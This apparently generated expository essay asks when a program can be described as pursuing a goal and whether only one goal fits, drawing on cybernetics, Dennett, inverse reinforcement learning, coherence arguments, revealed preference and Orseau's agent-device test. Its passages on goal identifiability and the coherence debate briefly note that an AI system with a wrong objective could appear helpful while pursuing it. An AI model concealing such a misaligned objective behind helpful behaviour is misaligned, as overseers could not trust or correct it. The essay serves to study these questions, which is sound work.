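# When a Program Can Be Described as Pursuing a Goal, and Whether Only One Goal Fits

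## What it means to describe a program by a goal

A goal description explains what a program does as the pursuit of something, given assumptions about the program's beliefs and competence. People often describe machines this way, as when a chess player says the software sacrificed a bishop to get at the king, or a householder complains that the thermostat is trying to overheat the house. A mechanical explanation of the same event would trace the input through the code to the output, and the two explanations can both be correct.

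Describing a program by a goal raises a question of existence (does some goal account for what the program does?) and a question of uniqueness (if so, do other goals account for it just as well?). The answers are independent. A program may act so erratically that no goal helps predict it, or it may fit a dozen goals that are all consistent with its behaviour so far but imply different behaviour next week. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between whether a system pursues goals and which goals it pursues. It argues that the second question matters in practice because a capable system with the wrong objective may still look helpful if helpful behaviour also serves that objective.

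### Torpedoes, chess computers and thermostats

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) was an early attempt to say which machines have purposes. The short essay grew out of wartime engineering and helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to another object or event.

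Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague and relied on examples. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun serves the purposes of whoever holds it, but it fires just as well at random. They considered a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism different because the purpose is part of how the machine itself works. Signals from the target keep correcting its course. Engineers call this negative feedback, and Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour could be considered to require it.

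The proposal ran into trouble on both questions. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reviews later attempts to define goal-directedness by what a system does and judges that they have probably failed. None of them can at once exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, identify *the* goal of a process, and allow for goals that are never reached, such as a salmon's home stream that has dried up. The marble is a problem for deciding whether a system has a goal at all, because a definition that includes it is too broad. On whether only one goal fits, Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. This movement keeps the light around them roughly constant, and on Wright's account it also keeps their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen varies with sunlight. (Okasha notes that the real biology is a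 little different.) Watching the plankton in an undisturbed pond would not show whether their goal is constant light or constant oxygen, but an experimenter with an artificial lamp can vary the light independently of the oxygen.

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) shifted the focus from the machine to the person trying to predict it. He described three strategies, or stances, for predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, which would work in principle but be hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works, so the prediction can fail if the machine breaks down. From the intentional stance, one attributes certain information and goals to the machine and predicts that it will make the most rational move given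 those. This also assumes that the program is well designed, so any weakness in its play can falsify the prediction. Dennett nevertheless thought the intentional stance was a human opponent's best hope against the strongest programs of the day, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

On this view the choice of stance is a practical matter. The same person can treat the computer as a rational opponent during the game, as a design when improving it, and as a physical object when repairing it. But if anyone may adopt the intentional stance towards anything, goals become very easy to attribute. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, raises this difficulty himself with the example of a lectern in a lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. It should then stay put, and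 it does. He argues that the lectern does not qualify because the description yields no new prediction. Everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing, and picked the belief and the desire to match. A trivial goal is one that fits only because it restates the behaviour or because it favours no possible outcome over any other. Much of the argument about whether a fitting goal exists depends on whether trivial goals count, since McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system admits some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs if they do.

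In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), partly to provoke, credits a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He grants that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, but argues that such descriptions are useful for larger programs, even to someone who has the complete code. The program's state at a given moment may be hard to observe, a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and a claim about what the program believes and wants can cover situations that no finite number of simulations would reach. There is some benefit even for thermostats, because the same belief and goal apply to models that measure temperature in different ways.

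McCarthy also saw that a standard for judging such ascriptions does not guarantee that any ascription meets it, or that only one does. This did not worry him much, because he expected ascribing beliefs and goals to systems of practical interest to be like solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a cryptogram's solution is unique, yet two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. Dennett likewise allowed that two interpretations might fit about equally well, but thought the possibility negligible in practice for human beings. Later mathematical work gives more reason for concern, at least when behaviour is the only evidence. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, where several goals typically fit the same behaviour exactly.

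These authors differ on what a successful goal description proves. In 1971 Dennett set aside whether the chess computer *really* has beliefs and desires, but ten years later he held that all there is to being a believer is being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) claims, more cautiously, that the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents is good evidence that they are agents. McGregor and colleagues work with "as-if" agency, which leaves open whether a true agent needs something more. One can ask which goals fit a program, and how many, without settling this dispute, and the definitions below do not assume an answer to it.

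### Program, policy and machine

The word "program" can refer to three distinct things: the code, the policy, or the physical system that runs the code, together with its sensors, wiring and surroundings. The policy is the rule that maps what the program has observed to an action, or to a probability for each action.

Different code can produce the same policy. One programmer might write a thermostat as a two-line table of readings and responses. Another might store a target temperature, simulate the effect of each action and select the one predicted to bring the room closest to the target. If the two programs respond alike to every input, they have the same policy, and an observer who sees only their inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) studied only the relation of output to input and left internal organisation to what it called functional analysis.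 The division persists in AI research, where *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) sorts methods of looking for goals into behavioural ones and mechanistic ones, which examine a model's internal states.

A policy also contains more than any record of behaviour, because it specifies what the program *would* do after every possible sequence of inputs, including inputs it never receives. McGregor and colleagues assume that their imaginary observer knows the whole policy, and most theorems about inferring goals from behaviour rest on the same assumption. An engineer with a month of logs knows much less, so any ambiguity that remains for that observer also remains for the engineer.

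The physical system matters because a program's code and policy do not determine what its inputs and outputs are about. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism, with other attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its code and its responses to signals would stay the same, but nobody would still say that it was trying to keep a room comfortable. Results about the code, the policy or the physical system therefore need not apply to the other two. For example, a proof that two goals fit the same policy does not show whether the code explicitly represents one of them.

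### A controller with two readings

A simple heating controller can illustrate the remaining definitions. It has two possible readings, *cold* and *warm*, and two actions, *heat* and *off*. Whatever the current reading, the next one is warm if the controller chooses *heat* and cold if it chooses *off*. The controller chooses *heat* when the reading is cold and *off* when it is warm, so its readings alternate for as long as it runs.

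Its policy is to heat when the reading is cold and stay off when it is warm. Either action can be assigned to each reading, so there are four policies that depend only on the current reading and involve no chance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines a policy more broadly, allowing the action to depend on the whole history, as in "heat after two cold readings in a row".

The environment the program acts on consists of the possible states and how each action changes them. It is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the controller's environment, the states are the two readings, and every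 transition has probability 1.

A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ attaches a number to each step from state $s$ through action $a$ to next state $s'$. Suppose that the room is a larder and the owner wants it cold: the reward is 1 for each step that ends in a cold reading and 0 for any other. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The total that the program is supposed to maximise, called the return, is

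$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a larder that nobody ever heats earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

A utility function, which assigns a number to a whole outcome or history, is the more general form of a goal. Some utility functions are not discounted sums of rewards. For example, a utility function could be 1 if the larder is cold at least once and 0 if it never is. Delaying the first cold reading by a step would shrink any discounted reward for it, but the utility would stay at 1. Skalse and Abate mention their earlier work on natural preferences that no reward function can express, so proving that no reward function fits a program does not show that no goal does.

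A policy is optimal if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest value, where the value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the larder, the optimal policy is to leave the heater off at both readings. A policy that leaves the heater off when the larder is cold and turns it on when the larder is warm also earns the full 10 if the larder starts cold, because a warm reading never occurs. It is still not optimal, because it would wrongly turn the heater on if the larder were ever warm.

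Real agents make mistakes, and a common way to allow for them is the noisily rational policy, also called Boltzmann-rational. It takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how reliably the program chooses the better action. In the larder, heating for one step lowers the return by exactly one unit, so the heater stays off about 73 per cent of the time when $\beta = 1$ and about 95 per cent when $\beta = 3$.

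A goal is compatible with a program's behaviour if, under stated assumptions about beliefs and competence, it yields exactly that behaviour. Changing the assumptions can therefore change whether a goal is compatible. For example, a heater that stays off 73 per cent of the time at either reading is compatible with the larder goal if we assume noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$, but not if we assume optimal action.

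The last definition, description length, measures simplicity. An object's description length is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a given programming language, that outputs it. A very short program can output a million steps of "heat, off, heat, off", while a record of a million coin tosses will almost always need about a million bits. Orseau and colleagues use lengths of this kind to compare describing a system as a mechanism with describing it as an agent. The choice of language affects the result, since a language with a built-in command for the controller's rule could express that rule in very few bits.

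Someone who hears the two-reading controller called a thermostat will probably say that it is trying to keep the room warm. As a reward function, this *warmth goal* gives 1 for each step that ends in a warm reading. Someone who sees only the log, where the readings alternate at every step, might say that the controller is trying to make the reading change. This *change goal* gives 1 whenever the next reading differs from the present one. A programmer reading the code might say that the controller is trying to follow its rule. This *rule goal* gives 1 for heating on a cold reading and for staying off on a warm one.

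## Why some goal can always be found, and when one cannot

The rule goal fits the two-reading controller perfectly, and a goal of the same kind fits any program that behaves deterministically. Under the rule goal, the controller earns 1 at every step, so its return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Any other policy departs from the rule at some reading with probability $p > 0$. It expects to earn $1-p$ at that step and can earn at most 1 at each later step, so its return from that reading is at most $10-p$. The controller's policy is therefore the only optimal one.

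The proof has nothing to do with heaters. For any deterministic policy $\pi$, define

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the same reasoning applies. If the policy depends on the whole history, put the history in place of the state $s$. The numbers need a small change when a run can end early, because a program might then collect more in total by breaking its rule once to avoid being switched off. Paying 0 for obeying the rule and −1 for breaking it solves this. Obedience then earns the highest possible total, however long the run lasts.

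A constant reward fits even more programs. If every step gives the same reward $c$, every policy has a return of $c/(1-\gamma)$ and is therefore optimal, including one that chooses its actions by tossing coins. This goal is trivial because it doesn't help predict what a program will do. The rule goal is enough to predict every action, but it is also trivial because only someone who already knows the policy can write it down.

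The rule-goal construction does not fully extend to random behaviour. Suppose a controller tosses a fair coin to decide whether to heat whenever the reading is cold. If this is optimal for some reward, then heating and staying off must be equally good at a cold reading, since otherwise the controller would do better by always choosing the better action. But then a controller that always heats at a cold reading is optimal too. So if we assume optimal action, some rewards make the coin-tosser optimal, but no reward makes it the only optimal controller.

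### Choosing the beliefs as well as the goal

McGregor and colleagues prove a similar result for an observer who may attribute beliefs to the program as well as a goal. Their central object is the *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that receives the program's actions and sends back readings. It also produces a signal, hidden from the program, that shows success or no success at each step. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. The imagined environment may look nothing like the real one, because it represents the world the observer interprets the program as believing it is in.

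Every program is optimal for some teleo-environment, such as one in which success never occurs. There, every policy has a success probability of zero, so all are optimal, just as they are under a constant reward. The more informative theorem is that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic.

The proof, in the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), builds a test that only one policy passes with certainty. For as long as the heating controller followed its rule, the imagined environment would send cold and warm readings at random, each with probability one half, and give a three-quarters chance of success at every step. Once the controller departed from the rule, the environment would turn into what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, where success never occurs.

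The controller gets an unlimited number of chances, so it succeeds with probability 1. Compare a controller that begins with the same action but then heats whatever the reading. It goes wrong when it responds to its first warm reading. Both sides send their signals at the same moment, so a response comes one step after the reading, and a controller whose first warm reading is the $k$-th has had $k+1$ chances to succeed before doom sets in. Its probability of never succeeding is

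$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{28}$$

which is small but greater than zero, so it is not optimal. The readings have to be random because the environment must check the program's response to everything it might observe. Success has to stay uncertain because a program that was sure it had already succeeded could do anything afterwards at no cost. Any chance strictly between zero and one would serve as well as three quarters.

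A policy that involves chance cannot be the only optimum. It is a mixture of other policies, and its success probability is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well.

McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as, in a sense, a no-go theorem. It shows that being uniquely optimal for some goal implies nothing about a system's behaviour except that it is deterministic. Defining agents as systems that are optimal for some goal therefore does not let an observer identify them by their behaviour, since plenty of things that nobody would call agents are also deterministic. McGregor and colleagues direct this at the attempt by Orseau and colleagues to separate agents from devices by observing them, and say only that it raises a challenge for such methods. That wording is fair, because the theorem does not rule out a test that first restricts which goals count,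 or ranks some above others, for instance by how short their descriptions are.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no such ranking. It permits the interpretation that a robot believes it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success, which they doubt would often be useful. They suspect that limiting what a program can compute or remember would help. Such limits do change the result, because a random policy can be uniquely optimal among policies without memory. In one puzzle, an absent-minded driver must pass one junction and turn at the next to get home, but the two look identical and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns, he turns too early, and if he never turns, he misses the exit. Turning with probability one half gets him home one time in four, and no other policy without memory does as well.

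### What coherence arguments establish

A dispute about advanced AI centres on the same construction. An expected utility maximiser assigns a utility to each outcome and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Coherence arguments are meant to show that anyone who chooses differently will lose out by their own standards. Suppose a diner will pay a penny to swap pineapple pizza for onion, another to swap onion for mushroom, and another to swap mushroom for pineapple. After three swaps the diner has the original pizza and is three pence poorer. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts from circular preferences like these to explain why one would think about sufficiently advanced AI in terms of expected utility and probability.

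Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, challenges a longer argument that people build on this basis. Its first premise is that an agent that departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Humans should not expect to notice such failures in an agent much more intelligent than they are, because the agent could notice them too. The agent will therefore look to humans like an expected utility maximiser. Its conclusion is that the agent is dangerous, because expected utility maximisers are dangerous.

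Shah accepts everything up to the last step. His objection, as Fernandez (2019) summarises it in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. To show that any behaviour maximises some utility function, Shah uses the rule goal with histories in place of states, so that $U(h,a)=1$ if the policy would take action $a$ after history $h$ and 0 otherwise. His examples of behaviour that is not goal-directed are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table of randomly generated actions. He does not define "goal-directed" formally and relies on the reader to agree that these are not goal-directed. In his view the familiar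 dangers come from goal-directed systems, or from systems that explicitly maximise a reward, so maximising some utility function is no evidence that a system is dangerous.

This is compatible with a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, even though the diner seems to violate one of its conditions. The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. It states that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Shah explains that whether the diner violates transitivity depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a complete history of the universe, an observer can always rank the history that the agent chose above the others, so no cycle appears. Perhaps the diner wanted precisely that sequence of swaps. If outcomes are snapshots of the world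 at a single time, the conditions rule out more behaviour, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system would care only about snapshots, when people care about more than that.

The fullest reply comes from Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but thinks the right test is whether it makes some behaviour more likely. She also argues that coherence depends on a system's internal preferences as well as its actions. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for 7 dollars, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for roughly what 5 would have bought. Some utility function ranks that exact sequence of purchases highest. But if the assistant actually has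 preferences about gyms and money, and weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next, both it and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses, and less wasteful rivals may displace it.

Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of trades. And an agent that stops working against itself will push harder towards whatever it favours. She presents these as plausible hypotheses and notes that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, that humans have remained incoherent throughout their history, and that the arguments may not even apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

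Training might also push systems to care about results. A process that scores a system on its results will mark it down for running in circles, even if doing so maximises some utility function over histories. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to care about results, but it needs evidence about training. Shah leaves room for this possibility. He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and he expects a system with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple. He and Grace therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour. Their remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns which preferences real systems have and how strongly anything pushes those systems to make those preferences coherent.

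*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes a part of the argument that Shah had conceded, that theorems show agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. Cox's theorem, which people also cite, is about degrees of belief too and does not mention dominated strategies. The post adds that an agent whose preferences violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions cannot count as an expected utility maximiser. This is compatible with Shah's claim that every policy maximises something, because the post is about an agent's preferences and Shah's claim is about what an observer can infer from its behaviour.

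### Rewards on states alone

The existence question becomes a real one as soon as we limit which goals are allowed. Suppose that a reward may depend only on the reading a step leads to, so that a step ending in a warm reading pays $r_W$ and one ending in a cold reading pays $r_C$. The controller's two actions have the same effects at either reading, so the best return available from the next step onward is some number $V$ that does not depend on the reading. At a cold reading, then,

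$$Q^*(\text{cold},\text{heat}) = r_W + \gamma V, \qquad Q^*(\text{cold},\text{off}) = r_C + \gamma V$$

and at a warm reading the two actions have the same two values. The controller heats when the reading is cold, which is optimal only if $r_W \ge r_C$. It stays off when the reading is warm, which is optimal only if $r_C \ge r_W$. Both hold only when $r_W = r_C$, so the only state reward that fits is a constant one.

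The warmth goal therefore does not fit the controller, although it is the natural reading of a thermostat. Starting from cold, the controller earns $1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + \dots$, or about 5.3, while a heater that never switches off earns 10. The goal still does not fit if we allow for noisy mistakes, because a noisily rational program with a state reward would heat with the same probability at both readings, and the controller does not.

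The change goal is not a reward on states, since it depends on two successive readings. But if we redefine the state to include the previous reading as well as the current one, a reward on the new states can equal 1 whenever the two readings differ, and the controller is again uniquely optimal. Which goals are excluded by allowing only "rewards on states alone" therefore depends on what the state includes. The same issue arises on a larger scale with Shah's distinction between snapshots and histories. Someone who claims that no state-based goal fits a program also needs to defend their description of the states.

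### Shoppers and linear controllers

Economists make a comparable restriction when they ask whether a shopper is maximising anything. The shopper's utility may depend on the goods bought but not on the prices, the date or the order of purchases. Suppose apples cost 2 pounds each and pears 1 pound, and a shopper buys two apples and no pears. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two pears and no apples. Both times the shopper spends 4 pounds when the other basket would have cost only 2. No utility function that always puts some value on having more can account for both choices.

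*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) sets out the general rule, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A basket $x$ is directly revealed preferred to $y$ if the shopper bought $x$ when $y$ cost no more, and revealed preferred if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x$ to $y$. The data satisfy GARP if, whenever $x$ is revealed preferred to $y$, the shopper never bought $y$ at prices where $x$ would have cost strictly less. Afriat's theorem (1967) states that some continuous and strictly increasing utility function explains a finite set of purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP.

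One way to check is to look for a utility level $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each purchase $t$, where $\lambda_t$ is roughly the value of an extra pound at that moment. With prices $p_t$ and baskets $x_t$, these must satisfy

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

for every pair of purchases. For the apples and pears, this requires $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding the two gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive. A shopper who instead bought four pears in the first week and four apples in the second would pass easily, and a taste for as much fruit as possible would explain both purchases.

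A constant utility function would explain any purchases, even inconsistent ones, so the theorem needs a condition that excludes it to make the hypothesis of utility maximisation testable. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states the theorem with local nonsatiation, which is enough. Under this condition, there is always another basket, arbitrarily close to any given one, that the shopper would like better. If a utility function that meets this condition fits the purchases, then so does one that is strictly increasing, continuous and concave. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, concludes that purchases cannot reveal whether a shopper's utility is concave. Assuming concavity therefore adds no further test of the hypothesis.

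Control engineers reached a similar kind of result in 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked which linear controllers are optimal for some quadratic cost. Suppose that a system's state $x$, a list of numbers such as temperatures, changes according to $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, where $u$ is the control. A linear controller sets $u_t = Kx_t$ for a fixed matrix $K$. A quadratic cost charges $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$ at each step, so it penalises both error and effort. Finding the best $K$ for a given $Q$ and $R$ is a textbook problem, and Kalman's question runs the other way. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) treats it as a search for suitable cost matrices. Under standard technical conditions, $K$ is optimal for some cost if there are matrices $P$, $Q$ and $R$, with $P$ and $Q$ positive semidefinite and $R$ positive definite, such that

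$$P = Q + A^\top P(A+BK), \qquad RK + B^\top P(A+BK) = 0$$

Here $x^\top P x$ measures the future cost of starting from $x$. For a fixed $K$, both equations are linear in the unknown matrices, so a computer can check whether a solution exists. If none exists, the controller is not optimal for any cost of this form.

If a room's temperature error stays the same unless the controller acts, then $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$. A controller that corrects half the error each time, $u = -0.5x$, is optimal for the cost $x^2 + 2u^2$. Another controller overcorrects, with $u = -1.5x$, which turns an error of 1 degree into −0.5, then 0.25. The error still dies away, but the gentler controller leaves errors of the same size at every step with a third of the effort, so no cost that penalizes effort can favour the overcorrecting one. The equations lead to the same conclusion, since they require $P = -3R$. If only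 error is penalized, correcting all of it at once is better than either. The overcorrecting controller is optimal only for a cost that is zero everywhere, which is the constant reward in another form.

A controller can therefore be stable and useful without being optimal for any quadratic cost, which matters to engineers who want a machine to imitate a human expert. The 2020 paper requires the fitted controller to satisfy Kalman's condition, so that it keeps the stability and robustness of an optimal one. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) agrees that this requirement can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed when the expert is optimal for some quadratic cost, but warns that it can bias the result when the expert is not. Failing Kalman's condition rules out only quadratic goals. The rule goal still fits the overcorrecting controller because it fits every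 deterministic policy.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

Even a reward that depends on both states and actions cannot always capture a task that is more than a single policy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who can tell a learning agent what to do only through a reward function on states, actions and next states. They study three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they prove that some environment has a task that no such reward function captures.

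Suppose the heating controller's owner will accept any policy that uses each action at exactly one reading. The two such policies are the original controller and its opposite, which stays off when the reading is cold and heats when it is warm. If both are optimal, then heating and staying off must both be among the best actions at both cold and warm readings. Always heating and never heating are then optimal too, although the owner wanted to exclude them. The same problem arises in any environment of this type, because an optimal policy may choose any of the best actions in each state, regardless of its choices elsewhere. A task that links choices in different states can rule out some of the resulting combinations. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

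Abel and colleagues also describe a single policy that no reward singles out. This is consistent with the triviality result, which uses a different standard of comparison. Abel and colleagues judge a policy by its return from the starting state, so two policies that differ only in a state they never reach always tie. If the larder starts cold, the two larder heaters that differ only at a warm reading tie in this way under every reward. The rule goal separates them only if a policy must be optimal in every state, including those it never visits.

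Inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues randomly sampled sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. Their test is a linear program that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the proportion of expressible sets fell as the policies within a set differed more from one another. More sets were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others and did not also have to tie with each other. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them, so a designer who is unsure where the agent will operate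 may have no suitable reward to give.

Some of these limits disappear if a goal can combine several reward functions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such goals can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Changing the state can also remove limits. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Abel and colleagues define both the tasks and the rewards on the same state space, which was chosen because it is enough to predict the next state. If the grid robot's state also records its first move, a reward can give 1 for each later move in the same direction. If the state records the robot's entire history, including its own actions, even a reward on states alone can reproduce the rule goal, and every deterministic program has a fitting goal again.

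## When a goal is a shorter description than the mechanism

The rule goal fits every deterministic program, but writing it down takes about as many bits as writing down the policy. Other goals can be much shorter. Suppose a robot in a maze of 10,000 cells always takes the shortest path to one particular cell. Listing its move in every cell, at two bits a move, takes 20,000 bits. Naming the target cell takes 14 bits, and anyone with a map and a method for finding shortest paths can then work out the moves. On this view, a goal description is worth using when the goal and the optimiser (here, the path-finding method) are together shorter than the rule that maps inputs to outputs.

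Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, uses description length as a test of when to take the intentional stance. Telling someone what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten their description of future events by more than the length of the message. There must also be no better description that leaves optimisation out. For example, a coin that always lands heads can be described without supposing that it wants to.

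### Devices against agents

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. Their observer watches a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step, and computes the probability that the system is an agent rather than a device. The observer describes a device directly by its input-output rule.

The observer starts with a set of possible devices. Each device $d$ gives some probability to the outputs $y$ that the system produced in response to the inputs $x$. The observer gives each device a prior weight $w_d$ and averages:

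$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x)$$

In the general theory, the weight is $2^{-\ell_d}$, where $\ell_d$ is the length of the device's description in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

A second average runs over goals. For each utility function $u$, the observer works out the best actions in the environment and assumes that an agent takes one of them with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. Since the observer does not know how error-prone the agent is, the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. This gives a probability $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ for each goal, and then

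$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

If the observer thinks agents and devices equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Probabilities translate into description lengths because an efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits to record an outcome with probability $p$. If a run takes ten fewer bits to record under the agent average than under the device average, the system is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely to be an agent as a device.

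### Four balloons in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object that moves up, down, left or right in a walled grid containing four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. They allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The devices could react only to the kind of cell directly ahead (wall, empty or one of the four colours) and to their own last action. That makes 24 situations with four possible responses each, which gives about 280 trillion deterministic rules.

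The device average in effect learns the rule during the run. The first response in a new situation has probability 1/4. If the system keeps repeating that response, the repeats have probabilities 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. An object that goes round a small loop six times in open space meets four situations six times each. The six identical responses in each situation have a joint probability of 1/84, so recording the whole run of 24 moves takes about 26 bits. Without a model, it would take 48 bits.

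The results below are converted to bits from the natural logarithms that Orseau and colleagues report.

| What the object did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 29 | 66 | 0.00 |
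| Changed target on the way | 93 | 44 | 1.00 |
| Made 100 random moves | 204 | 208 | 0.08 |

The slow walk to the blue balloon still counts as agency because the balloon is hard to reach, and a rule that reacts only to the next cell explains the route even less well than the goal does. The method is limited because it assumes that every system is either an agent or a device. A hundred random moves take 200 bits to record without a model, and neither description does usefully better, yet the observer ends up 92 per cent confident that the system is a device.

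Orseau and colleagues handled the change of target in that run by letting the agent's goal change at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. If the goal has to stay fixed, the agent description takes 133 bits instead of 44, and the observer would call the same object a device. The run also shows that an observer can know a system has a goal without knowing which one. Between steps 3 and 19, the moves were evidence against the magenta balloon being the target, but they did not show which of the other three the object was heading for.

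Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but they think the temptation fades once we know its simple rule. They may be right, but the experiment did not test this, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals.

They also discuss three of Dennett's examples informally. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newtonian physics is the simpler description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go program, can play well without searching ahead. Describing its mechanism takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

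The case for describing AlphaGo by its goal is weaker than it sounds. The goal of winning also describes a perfect player, which AlphaGo's network is not. To recover the network's actual moves, a goal description must also specify each departure from the best move, which makes it longer, and nobody can compute the best move in most Go positions. The short description is still useful for predicting that the network will usually beat a weaker opponent, but it does not reproduce the network's policy.

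### Charging for the goal

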